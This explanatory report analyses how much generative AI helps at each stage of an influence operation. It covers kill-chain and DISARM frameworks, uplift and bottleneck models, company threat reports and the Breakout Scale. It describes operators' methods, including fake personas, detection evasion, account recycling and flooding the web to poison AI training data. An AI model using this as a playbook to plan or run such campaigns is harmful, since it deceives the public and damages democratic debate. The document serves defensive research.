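# How much AI helps at each stage of an influence operation

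## Influence operations and the frameworks that divide them into stages

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to manipulate opinion or political outcomes while hiding who runs it. The people behind one may pose as an independent news site, or as a few hundred unconnected voters who share a view. They often lie, but true information can also serve an influence campaign, as the DISARM Foundation notes in its *FAQs*. The foundation is a non-profit that maintains DISARM, an open catalogue of influence operation methods.

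Several related terms overlap with "influence operation". Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads to deceive, while misinformation is the same material passed on in good faith. European officials tend to use the term "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI) for manipulative and coordinated behaviour that is mostly legal and may come from states, non-state groups or their proxies.

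For a long time, people running influence operations had to choose between bots and paid staff. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the bots as repetitive, brittle and poor at conversation, and the staff as more plausible but slow and expensive. Large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, now write fluent, tailored messages at very little cost. How much this helps an operation depends on the other work it has to do.

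### Who runs them, and what they need first

States are the best-documented operators. *Trends in Online Influence Efforts* (Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt, 2020) counted 76 foreign efforts against 30 countries between 2013 and 2019, and another 20 in which governments targeted their own citizens. Some definitions would exclude the domestic efforts. *Understanding Influence Operations in Social Media* (Bergh, 2020), for example, reserves the term "influence operation" for attempts to sway people outside the actor's own legal control. The counts in *Trends* cover only campaigns by states and by ruling parties in autocracies, so they leave out campaigns by activists and by firms with private clients.

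Governments also outsource influence operations. In 2021, Sedova and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described a trade in which private companies sell influence as a service. Political groups run influence operations too, sometimes with little effort to hide them. In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) mention right-wing activists who in 2016 reportedly picked targets and coordinated bots in private Twitter chat rooms, and left-wing activists in Alabama who used publicly viewable spreadsheets to direct their supporters' posts.

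All of these people need a lot in place before anyone sees a post. Nimmo and Hutchins write that an operation must at least be able to get online, which requires an IP address and probably an email address or a phone number for verification. A website needs hosting and an administrator. Social media accounts need names and faces that won't expose the operation. Some operators also need premises. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" whose staff posed as Americans online, began in 2013 by renting offices in Saint Petersburg, and a successor operation acquired a building in Ghana in early 2020. The agency also bought credit card and bank account numbers from online sellers.

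### Why analysts borrowed the kill chain

Defenders of computer networks had already developed a way to analyze attacks that require many steps in order. In 2011 Hutchins, then at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and two co-authors described an intrusion as a "kill chain" of seven phases, which Bergh reproduces. The attacker researches a target (reconnaissance), hides malicious code in a file such as a PDF (weaponization), and sends it (delivery). The code runs by exploiting a flaw in the target's software (exploitation) and leaves a back door (installation). The attacker uses the back door to take control from outside (command and control) and finally steals or destroys what they came for (actions on objectives). The model appeals to defenders because the attacker must complete all seven phases, so blocking any one of them stops the attack.

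The security technologist Bruce Schneier carried the idea over to propaganda. Schneier (2019), in *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain*, started from Operation Infektion, the Soviet campaign of the 1980s to spread the rumour that the United States had created HIV in a weapons programme. A *New York Times* video series had broken that campaign into seven steps, which Schneier updated and extended to eight:

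1. Find the cracks in a society.
2. Seed distortion through alternative narratives.
3. Wrap the narratives in kernels of truth.
4. Build audiences.
5. Conceal your hand.
6. Cultivate "useful idiots" who will spread the story.
7. Deny everything.
8. Play the long game.

Schneier proposed a defence against each step. For example, fast public attribution counters concealment, and platforms can make it harder to build an audience by deleting propagandists' accounts.

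Bergh tried a closer translation, phase by phase. Reconnaissance becomes finding issues to exploit, weaponization becomes choosing outlets and creating content, and delivery becomes posting. Exploitation fits less easily because it has to happen in a person's mind, where the message must first escape outright rejection and then win some attention. Malicious code runs whenever it reaches the flaw it was written for, but a reader may scroll past a message or share a link without opening it. Bergh therefore treats an influence operation as a process that its instigator does not wholly control.

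CSET's 2021 framework, RICHDATA, also follows a campaign through to the audience. It starts with reconnaissance, moves through infrastructure, content, amplification and sustained trolling, and ends with the operation changing people's minds or moving them to act.

### The ten links, and PeaceData

Hutchins later joined Meta's influence operations team, and in 2023 published a new chain with Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations. They wanted one vocabulary for hacking, fraud, harassment and political interference, because real operations mix them. Their Online Operations Kill Chain has ten links, more than most, and they explain the length by where it begins. Most chains open with reconnaissance. Nimmo and Hutchins argue that anyone who scouts targets on social media has probably already obtained an email address and an account and disguised both. (They weren't quite the first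 to start earlier: Watts (2019), in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Advanced Persistent Manipulators*, opens with "staging".)

One of their worked examples is PeaceData, which dates from just before text generators came into common use. On 1 September 2020, Facebook announced that it had removed 13 accounts and two pages, which it attributed to people associated with past activity by the Internet Research Agency. The network mostly promoted peacedata.net, a website presented as an independent news outlet in English and Arabic (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020, *IRA Again*). According to Dark Reading's *Facebook & Twitter Remove Russian Accounts Spreading Disinformation*, the site seemed to be aimed at left-wing readers in the United States and Britain, and the tip about the network came from the FBI.

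Nimmo and Hutchins code the PeaceData case link by link. The first link is *acquiring assets*, where an asset is anything the operation controls or has access to. PeaceData's operators set up encrypted email, a PayPal account, the website, and profiles on Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn and two freelancing sites, and they acquired fake friends and followers. The second link, *disguising assets*, covers whatever makes the assets look genuine. The operators used AI image generators to make faces for invented staff, each of whom had a role in the newsroom and a matching identity across several platforms. For *gathering information*, the third link, they copied articles from real news sites and searched for freelancers and suitable job boards. For *coordinating and planning*, they used encrypted email and WhatsApp. Nimmo and Hutchins also list a fake publishing partnership with outside websites under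 this link.

The fifth link, *testing platform defences*, means sending out trial material to see what gets caught. PeaceData has no entry for it. *Evading detection* covers any repeated method of getting past defences, such as the deliberate misspellings used in other operations. PeaceData's operators did this by hiring native-language authors who did not know whom they were working for, a professional translator, and an American to run political advertisements on Facebook.

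The next two links cover reaching an audience. *Indiscriminate engagement* is posting with no visible attempt to reach anyone in particular, which Nimmo and Hutchins call "post and pray". They found no evidence of it at PeaceData. Under *targeted engagement* they list nine activities, including cold messages to possible contributors on LinkedIn and links shared into politically sympathetic Facebook groups. They found no sign of *compromising assets*, which is breaking into accounts or information that belongs to someone else. The tenth link, *enabling longevity*, covers attempts to survive exposure. PeaceData's operators had given unwitting outsiders administrative rights over some of their social media assets, and after the takedown they denied everything in a public statement and privately to their contributors.

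Six of the nine activities under targeted engagement concern finding, courting or paying contributors. The translator and the native-language authors appear under evasion, the copied articles under information gathering, and the political slant that editors added to some pieces under targeted engagement. The number of entries doesn't show how much time or money each activity took. Still, the people who ran PeaceData plainly went to some trouble to obtain text that read as if a native speaker had written it, and no single one of the ten links covers that work.

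### DISARM

DISARM does have such a place. According to DISARM's own account, volunteers in a Credibility Coalition working group began the catalogue in December 2018 under the name AMITT and modelled it on MITRE ATT&CK, the standard reference list of hackers' techniques. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the catalogue merged in 2022 with an offshoot developed by MITRE and Florida International University and took its present name.

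The catalogue has four phases. An operator chooses the outcome they want in the *plan* phase and assembles people, networks, channels and content in the *prepare* phase. *Execute* runs from first exposure to wrap-up. In *assess*, the operator reviews how well the operation worked to inform the next plan. Each phase contains tactics, which are the operator's intermediate goals, and each tactic contains techniques, which are concrete ways of reaching that goal. Debunk.org's *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)* counts 16 tactics and 391 techniques in the current version, 1.6.1. *Plan* has three tactics, *prepare* and *execute* have six each, and *assess* has one. Of the techniques, 103 are main entries and 288 are subdivisions.

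Every entry has a code, so analysts who share no language can compare cases. For example, T0085.001 is the code for developing AI-generated text. Debunk.org, which investigates disinformation campaigns, applied the codes to a cluster of pro-Kremlin accounts on X known as the Sprinter network. One account posted between 140 and 533 times a day, and a detection firm identified at least 60 AI-generated posts across the network. The operators renamed some accounts, which made them look suspended, and kept using them. Each of these behaviours has a code, so another team can look for the same combination elsewhere.

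DISARM's codes change between versions, which matters when counting techniques across several years of reports. The DISARM Foundation promised to keep each code attached to its technique and expected most techniques to survive revision. But version 1.6.1 lacks "Create Inauthentic Accounts" (T0090), which Debunk.org used in its reports on the Sprinter network and on a fake-journalist scheme before Lithuania's 2024 election.

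All of this belongs to the Red framework, the half of DISARM that describes what operators do. The Blue framework lists 140 countermeasures, sorted by the earliest stage at which a defender would likely use each one. Blue is the weaker half. It came out of a 2019 volunteer workshop that collected responses seen around the world, including censorship, and the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework* page advises caution in using it. A countermeasure's inclusion is not evidence that it works. DISARM coding in reports nearly always refers to Red.

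Red is now close to an official standard in Europe. As late as 2022, Newman wrote in *Foreign information manipulation and interference defence standards* that no universal framework existed for describing such activity. The following year, the European Union and the United States agreed on a common standard for sharing information about it, with DISARM as the vocabulary.

### Both frameworks in five stages

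Ten links and 16 tactics are too many to keep in mind at once, and the two lists divide the same activity at different points. Five broader stages can cover both lists.

| Stage | Online Operations Kill Chain (links) | DISARM Red (tactics) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and management | Gathering information; coordinating and planning | Plan strategy; plan objectives; target audience analysis; select channels and affordances; assess effectiveness |
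| Content | None | Develop narratives; develop content |
| Accounts and fronts | Acquiring assets; disguising assets; testing platform defences; evading detection; compromising assets; enabling longevity | Establish social assets; establish legitimacy; persist in the information environment |
| Distribution | Indiscriminate engagement; targeted engagement | Microtarget; conduct pump priming; deliver content; maximise exposure; drive online harms |
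| Persuasion | None | Drive offline activity (in part) |

Some of these placements are judgement calls. Concealment and survival after a takedown are grouped with accounts and fronts because operators mostly disguise and replace accounts, websites and invented people. Measuring results is grouped with planning and management because operators measure in order to plan the next round. "Pump priming" is DISARM's term for releasing material on a small scale before the general release, and "online harms" means harassing or silencing opponents, which affects who gets heard. The last row is the loosest fit. Driving offline activity means encouraging people to do things such as attend a rally or join a protest, and an analyst can record the encouragement whether or not anyone turned up.

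### What the ten links leave out

Six of the ten links fall under accounts and fronts. None falls under content or persuasion, even though the earlier chains of Schneier, Bergh and CSET all included both.

Nimmo and Hutchins do not explain the omission directly. The most likely reason is their rule that the chain should include only behaviour that investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence. They say this rule excludes an operation's strategic goals, for example, and the same reasoning applies to the two empty rows. Investigators can see a finished post, but they usually cannot see who drafted it, how many drafts there were or what it cost. A change of mind is even harder to see. The paper's definition of engagement fits this explanation, because it covers any attempt to interact with people outside the operation, successful or not. Spamouflage, a Chinese network, gets a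 targeted-engagement entry for its hashtags, although its posts typically drew no response from anyone but its own accounts.

This is a sensible rule for platform investigators, who can act on an email domain or a recycled profile picture but can't do much with a guess about what readers believe. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to know what AI adds, because most research on AI and influence studies two questions that the chain leaves out. Experimenters test whether a model can write convincing propaganda, and whether readers believe it or can tell that a machine wrote it. Investigators mostly report on accounts, infrastructure and posting behaviour. The two kinds of evidence rarely describe the same part of an operation, so a striking result in one is weak support for a conclusion about the other.

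DISARM closes only some of the gap. It has tactics for narratives and for content, and an analyst can record that an operator used AI to write. But a code marks only that a technique was present, so the 60 AI-generated posts in the Sprinter network get the same code as a single one would. As Debunk.org points out, the presence of a technique doesn't show how many people saw the result or whether it changed what they believed.

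Olejnik and colleagues show what a fuller record might contain, though only in simulation. They ran a ten-phase campaign in an artificial social network of up to 100,000 software agents. They logged separately whether a post existed, whether the feed made it visible to a simulated citizen, whether the citizen came across it, and whether that encounter shifted the citizen's views. A post can fail at any of these steps. How far views shift depends on rules the researchers set in advance, so the simulation doesn't measure how persuadable real people are.

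### Do operations really run in sequence?

The oldest objection to staged models is that influence operations don't follow a fixed order. Schneier raised it in the same essay that proposed the eight steps. An intruder attacks one network through successive steps, so blocking any of them stops the attack. In an information operation, the steps overlap, can happen out of order, and spread over many sites and channels, so Schneier concluded that a defender would have to disrupt more than one step at once. Seven years later, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) also wrote in *Interrupting the Chain* that stages overlap, iterate and run in parallel. They still use a chain, with five stages based on how readers judge news, but only as a "taxonomy for intervention".

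Nimmo and Hutchins reply that their links are modular. The chain shows the possible phases of an operation, and not every operator goes through all of them. PeaceData supports this, since three of its ten links are empty and the gaps don't make the coding worse.

Modularity answers only half of the objection. It allows for links that an operator skips, but it helps less when an operation combines links or returns to earlier ones, and PeaceData did that too. Its operators used targeted engagement, the eighth link, to recruit writers, and then used the writers to evade detection, the sixth link. Nimmo and Hutchins acknowledge such returns under another heading. They write that persistent operators produce a "daisy-chain effect", in which the last links of one operation lead into the first links of the next. They propose calling an operation new once it has changed most of its procedures for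 acquiring and disguising assets, but they admit that this line is largely arbitrary.

Data on how operations combine methods also favour the critics, though not conclusively. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues sorted 80 documented incidents into seven strategies that they derived from DISARM, such as releasing a narrative or flooding a discussion with junk. Operators used more than one strategy in 74 of the 80 incidents, and four was the most common number. The coding doesn't record when each strategy began, so it is evidence that operators combine strategies but doesn't establish that they use them at the same time.

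So the strong version of the kill chain, in which one broken link stops the whole operation, does not carry over from network defence. Nimmo and Hutchins write in one place that disrupting one tactic can disrupt an entire operation, and in another that breaking a single link can disrupt "at least part" of it. The second, more cautious wording fits their cases better. When Meta blocked the first web domains of Doppelganger, a Russian operation that cloned the sites of European newspapers, the operators registered hundreds of new ones to redirect readers to the clones.

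DISARM's maintainers claim less for their phases. They say in their repository that they created them "so we could check we didn't miss anything", and the DISARM Foundation's *Report March 2026* still describes the catalogue as a checklist of harmful behaviours. Using the phases as a checklist avoids the objection but doesn't help a defender choose where to intervene.

The dependencies between activities matter for that, and some hold even when activities overlap or happen out of order. An operator needs an account before posting from it, and a post has to reach people before it can persuade them. Other dependencies are weaker than they look. An operator who loses a writer can hire another or copy an article, as PeaceData's operators were already doing. Facebook could remove the 13 accounts and two pages that promoted their website, but it couldn't delete the website, which was on its own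 domain.

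## How uplift at a stage is defined and measured

PeaceData's operators got their text by copying articles, hiring freelancers and paying a translator. A language model could have done much of that work. The difference it would have made is its uplift, which is what AI adds to an operator's speed, scale or quality compared with the best the same operator could do without it.

The baseline is therefore an operation that already works without generative AI. Its operators have message templates, hired writers and machine translation, and they can copy and paste. Anyone who compares a chatbot's output with nothing credits the chatbot with what those older methods already supplied.

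The baseline also differs between operators. A ministry with forty writers gains less from a chatbot than a lone activist does, even if it gives both the same text. An operator working in a foreign language gains fluency that a native speaker already has.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, also compares results with and without AI. It defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. The report introduces these terms in a chapter on hacking and doesn't explain how to score them. In an influence operation, speed could mean how soon after a news event the operator publishes a story, and scale could mean the number of articles, languages or invented people. Depth is the vaguest of the three, and its nearest equivalent is quality, such as how well a story fits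 local politics or how long an invented person's biography remains believable.

Defining uplift at a single stage by harm is awkward, because any harm comes at the end of the operation. An operator who can write ten times as many articles has had a large uplift in content, even if nobody reads them. It is easier to measure uplift at each stage in that stage's own terms (articles written, accounts kept active, real people reached) and then ask how much it adds to the eventual harm.

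### Marginal risk

The most careful published method for this kind of comparison comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted to know how much danger comes from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. Their answer was to look only at *marginal risk*, the risk that such a model adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. The method has six steps, and it works for influence operations generally:

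1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that harm already happens without the technology.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that the technology adds to the risk, given those existing harms and defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

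Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. For disinformation, they chose a study by Musser (2023), who identified the threat clearly and gave evidence that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. The analysis fell short at the fourth step because Musser didn't consider whether propagandists wanted more content than they had, or whether the content would work. Musser also left out the cost of distribution, including maintaining user profiles and avoiding moderation. Kapoor and colleagues think this cost probably overshadows the cost of writing. They give no figures to support that judgement, though much of the case for expecting a small uplift depends on it.

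Their method also requires a choice that discussions of uplift often skip: whether to measure what AI in general adds or what one company's model adds. A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how much the two can differ. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, already under way. ChatGPT had added nothing to the plan, but it is harder to say whether other AI had, since the user also described operations that ran on Chinese open-weight models.

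### A cost model and a bottleneck model

Two simple models show what happens to the rest of an operation when AI makes one stage much faster. All the numbers are illustrative.

The cost model asks how much cheaper the same operation becomes. Divide each stage's share of the old cost by its speed-up, and add up the results:

new cost = s₁/k₁ + s₂/k₂ + … + sₙ/kₙ

Here *s* is a stage's share of the cost before AI, and *k* is how many times faster AI makes that stage, so a stage that AI doesn't speed up has a *k* of 1. Persuasion has no row in the table because the operator pays for it through the other four stages.

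| Stage | Old cost | Content ten times faster | Everything except content twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and management | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Content | 40 | 4 | 40 |
| Accounts and fronts | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Distribution | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 70 |

A tenfold speed-up in content cuts the total cost only to 64% of the original. Even if content became free and instant, the total would not fall below 60%. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law in computer engineering. In the last column, doubling the speed of routine work, such as setting up accounts and writing reports for managers, saves nearly as much as the tenfold speed-up in content.

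The result depends heavily on each stage's share of the total cost. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that content is a small part of the cost, say 10%, the same tenfold speed-up lowers the total only to 91% of the original. The speed-up is also easy to overstate. If a model drafts an article in a tenth of the time, but an editor then spends 15% of the original time checking it, the stage is only four times faster.

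Few operators would simply pocket the savings, though. Many would try to do more, and the bottleneck model asks how much more they can do. It treats the stages as a line in which every post has to pass through each one, so the operation can achieve only as much as its tightest stage allows:

output = the smallest of c₁, c₂, … cₙ

where *c* is the capacity of each stage. Take an operation that can plan 500 posts a day, write 200, publish 100 from accounts that survive, and get 60 in front of anyone outside the operation. Its output is 60. If writing becomes ten times faster, it can write 2,000 posts a day and its output is still 60. Now suppose that the same operation had been able to write only 30 posts a day. The tenfold speed-up takes its writing capacity to 300, and output doubles from 30 to 60 before distribution stops it. The same tool is worthless to one operator and doubles the reach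 of another.

One of OpenAI's cases comes close to a natural test of this. A user connected to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by six different accounts on X. The most-seen tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-seen got 57 views from an account with 827. Six tweets are a tiny sample and their wording differed, but better prose seems very unlikely to have closed so large a gap.

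There are two good objections to the bottleneck model. First, it assumes that stages don't help each other, and sometimes they do. Varied, fluent posts can make a fake account look more like a person, so faster writing may also ease the limit on accounts. Second, the model uses averages, but an influence operation's success sometimes depends on a few posts catching on. If each post has a one-in-a-thousand chance, 100 posts give a 10% chance of at least one catching on, and 1,000 posts give a 63% chance. An operator who can produce many more posts could therefore gain a great deal even if nearly all of them fail.

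The lottery argument works only if each post has an independent chance of succeeding. A thousand posts from accounts that nobody follows all fail for the same reason, and extra ones add very little. So extra content should help most where an operator already has many ways to reach real readers, and least where the operator has none.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Estimating uplift with either model requires measurements both with and without AI. Very little evidence includes both for a whole operation.

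Field studies that follow one operation before and after it adopted AI come closest to the definition of uplift, because the baseline is the same operator's past. Researchers have done this with DCWeekly, a propaganda site that began using a language model partway through its life. But an operation may also hire staff or benefit from a big news story in the same month that it starts using a model, and a study of a single site can't easily separate those effects from the model's.

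Randomised experiments solve that problem. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, so any systematic difference in their views afterwards comes from the texts. Whether the experiment measures uplift depends on the comparison group. Comparing people who read AI propaganda with people who read nothing shows only whether the propaganda persuades. To measure uplift, researchers need a comparison group that read human-written propaganda, so they can see whether AI persuades *better*. In both designs, researchers make sure that participants see the text, which a real operator may be unable to do.

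Researchers could also randomly assign operators to use either AI or only ordinary tools. Kapoor and colleagues cite two biosecurity studies from early 2024 that made this kind of comparison. Both found that language models didn't significantly improve access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. This is the right comparison, but the finding is out of date because models have improved greatly since then.

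Tests in which AI agents run a campaign by themselves measure what models can do, which is an upper limit on what operators get from them in practice. To measure uplift, these tests also need a human team with the same task and budget for comparison.

Simulations are the furthest from real readers. Olejnik and colleagues measure "directional lift", which is how much further the simulated population moves toward the campaign's goal than in a matched run without operators. This differs from uplift because its baseline has no campaign, whereas the baseline for uplift is the same campaign run by people using older tools. A third run with cruder, scripted operators would come closer to measuring uplift.

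### Reading threat reports

Most of what is known about real operators' use of AI comes from threat reports, in which a company describes misuse that it found and stopped. These reports are the best public source on what operators ask models to do, because AI developers can see the drafting that outside investigators miss. Anthropic points out that an AI company may see an operation while it is being prepared, whereas a social media site typically sees it once its content is circulating.

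They are a much weaker source on how much the models helped. Anthropic writes, for instance, that some operators with few resources worked at a scale far beyond what they could have managed alone, and that others had Claude produce manuals, staff rankings and target databases that would otherwise have needed a staffed office. Both claims are plausible, but nobody observed these operators working without Claude, so the baseline is the company's own estimate.

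The cases are also unrepresentative. Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence operations, and the company says it picked the most notable and novel examples rather than typical ones. Company reports like this one miss careful operators who were never caught, people who used models from companies that don't publish reports, and people who ran open-weight models on their own hardware, where the developer can't see their activity by default.

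Some of the evidence comes from the operators themselves. The user who targeted Takaichi described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. These claims came from status reports that the user wanted ChatGPT to polish, and people who write status reports have a motive to impress their superiors. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag and memes online, which supports the claim that the campaign took place, but it found hardly any audience. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. OpenAI warns that this picture is probably incomplete, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

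The most common finding in these reports is that operations reach few real people, but this may be partly because takedowns cut them short. Anthropic says that most of the content it discovered drew little or no authentic engagement (reactions from real people outside the operation). It also says that in several cases it stepped in before the operators could build an audience.

One of its cases suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, ran about 70 fake news sites with matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts. It published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified got little visible response. Anthropic describes this as an early disruption, but the agency registered its domains in mid-2025 and the report covers no disruptions before December. The network apparently failed to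 find readers even though it had some months to do so.

Both companies also sell the products they are reporting on. They have motives to show that they catch abuse and to play down how much their models contributed to it. But an AI company can also gain from making its technology look powerful, so it isn't obvious which way the bias runs. Outsiders can check some of the facts. For example, Anthropic's investigation of a Russian operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project, which independently confirmed who was involved. But claims about uplift depend mostly on the prompt logs, which only the company has.

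### Counting AI use: the EU's 27%

The most often quoted figure about AI in influence operations is a count of incidents that involved AI. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, analysed 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. According to EEAS (2026), AI played some part in 147 of them (27%), compared with 41 in 2024, a rise of about 259%.

The increase is large. The previous report analysed 505 incidents, according to EUvsDisinfo, the service's counter-disinformation project. If the 41 cases came from that sample, the share using AI rose from 8% to 27%. The two periods don't match exactly, because the earlier survey ran from November 2023 to November 2024, according to the Irish Examiner's *Disinformation by hostile states a 'threat to democracies'*. In the foreword to the newer report, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, calls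 the growth exponential, but two data points aren't enough to establish that.

None of this measures uplift. Like a DISARM code, the count includes an incident whether AI wrote the entire campaign or supplied one cartoon. EEAS writes that much of the AI material in 2025 was poor, organic engagement stayed low and the overall impact was limited. It cites two Russian operations, Storm-1516 and Overload, whose AI videos ordinary viewers could easily recognise as fake.

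The total number of incidents EEAS records depends on how many its analysts have time to find and document. The total rose by only 7% while AI cases more than tripled, but this doesn't show that AI failed to increase what operators can do. EEAS says that its sample is neither exhaustive nor representative. Of the individual pieces of content it recorded, 88% were on X, partly because X makes its data easier to get than most other platforms do.

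The count could even be too low as a measure of AI use. Analysts can spot a cloned voice or a batch of near-identical articles, but they are unlikely to notice that an operator planned the campaign with a chatbot or used one to tidy up a human translation.

Figures on how often AI is used are easily mistaken for measures of uplift. Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*, write that generative AI offers a cheap way to create inauthentic content and increase the scale of such activity, "accounting for 27% of incidents in 2025". This figure shows only that AI was present in about a quarter of the incidents that one team examined, not that AI was responsible for a quarter of the problem.

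### The Breakout Scale

To find out whether uplift in content helps an operation reach an audience, investigators need to measure how far the operation spread. They most often use the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed in 2020 and explained again in a collection of essays by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). It measures how many communities see an operation's content and how many platforms the content is on. A community is a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source, such as a Facebook group or a local paper. "Platform" includes newspapers, broadcasters and celebrities as well as social media.

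| Category | What has happened | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform | Twitter bots that repeat a message and get retweets only from each other |
| Two | It is on several platforms without breaking out, or reaches several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually to no response |
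| Three | Several communities share it on several platforms | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up its posts |
| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Internet Research Agency accounts |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then Britain's opposition leader, presenting trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
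| Six | It causes a policy response or other real-world effect, or poses a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by an operation called Indian Chronicles |

Nimmo designed the scale for investigators who have to decide quickly how to respond to an operation when their evidence is incomplete. An operation in Category One or Two may be worth watching quietly until its source is clear. At Category Three, it may be better to tell the platforms but not yet the public, since publicity could push the operation into Category Four. Operations in Categories Five and Six usually warrant immediate exposure.

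A long campaign can have several ratings. Spamouflage was normally in Category Two, but one of its videos reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers. Secondary Infektion made a similar jump with the leaked trade documents. The lottery argument may not fully apply to that case, because the operation's greatest success came from a leak and not from the forgeries it had posted for years. A tool for producing more forgeries might not have brought that success any sooner.

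The categories also rank operations without measuring the size of the differences between them. OpenAI put the Rybar-linked operation at the top of Category Three, although Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. It gave a higher rating, the low end of Category Four, to a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. That campaign's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, but some of its articles had appeared on Argentine regional news sites. Both ratings follow the rules, but the lower-rated operation may well have reached more people. A move from Category Two to Category Four doesn't mean that anything doubled, and it can't be credited to AI without a comparison to a similar operation that didn't use AI.

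Nimmo's scale rates an operation's *potential* impact, and Nimmo doesn't claim that it measures the effect on the audience. The reasoning is that going unseen indicates failure, but being seen doesn't guarantee success. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares six frameworks and finds that most of them don't clearly separate potential impact from *effective* impact. Potential impact is estimated from digital traces such as views and shares. Effective impact means changed attitudes or actions offline, and showing it often requires research on human subjects.

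SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) takes the stricter position that the only rigorous way to assess digital influence is to compare changes in behaviour with what would probably have happened without the operation. It treats views and shares as useful only for estimating that change. This is the right definition of success, but investigators can almost never meet the standard while an operation is running. For them, the Breakout Scale works best as a filter. They can use it to rule out a large effect on public opinion when nobody saw the content, but when many people did, the effect remains uncertain.

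### Harms that don't spread

Even when used as a filter, the scale assumes that an operation needs an audience. A 2026 proposal, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, argues that this is true of only one prominent kind of operation, the kind meant to go viral. Its framework adds three things that a measure of spread misses: individual conversations between people and AI, fake personas that slowly become part of a community, and false information that ends up inside AI models.

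Recent cases fit all three. Anthropic describes operators who cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. A handful of private chats would barely register on the Breakout Scale, but they could still put people in prison. Anthropic had community integration in mind in April 2025, when it called for new frameworks centred on relationship building in its report on a commercial network of personas that promoted clients' political views. On information inside models, EEAS reports that Portal Kombat, a prolific Russian network of sites, is suspected of flooding the internet with poor multilingual content to influence the data that AI companies train on. If that is the aim, it hardly matters whether anyone visits the sites.

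A scale that counts spread also can't measure suppression, which succeeds when fewer people see something. For example, the Chinese law enforcement user claimed that operators had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of reports against the replies until X restricted the account. OpenAI found that the account was restricted but couldn't confirm why.

The objection limits what low ratings prove. When an operation that wanted a mass audience stays in Category Two, it has failed by its own standard, and AI's help with the writing made little difference. The same rating is almost no evidence of whether an operation succeeded if it aimed to influence a dozen activists or the contents of a training set. More useful evidence would be how many of the activists replied and how long they kept talking, or how often a chatbot repeats the planted claim. The Breakout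 Scale is still the usual measure. Anthropic used it in September 2026, more than a year after calling for another measure to use alongside it.

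## Planning, audience research and day-to-day management

The people running an influence operation have to set its goals, choose and research its audience, assign work, and report the results to their superiors. Outsiders used to learn about this work mostly from leaks and court cases, but can now read about some of it in AI developers' threat reports.

### Choosing aims: the campaign against Sanae Takaichi

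The most detailed case involves a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi, later Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia.

According to OpenAI, the user already had six tactics and asked for help turning them into a plan. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi, and pose as foreign residents to email Japanese politicians complaints about her stance on immigration. They would also stir up anger over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, and play up American tariffs to distract people from relations with China. The last tactic was to spread cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

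So the user had the target and the main messages before opening ChatGPT. The user still needed the work of a junior strategist, turning a boss's list into a plan a team could carry out.

After ChatGPT refused, the user sent nothing for about two weeks. The status report that followed covered five of the six themes, all but Inner Mongolia. According to the report, operators had asked Japanese influencers for support. Another model or a person may have written the plan in the meantime. The refusal delayed the campaign by those two weeks at most.

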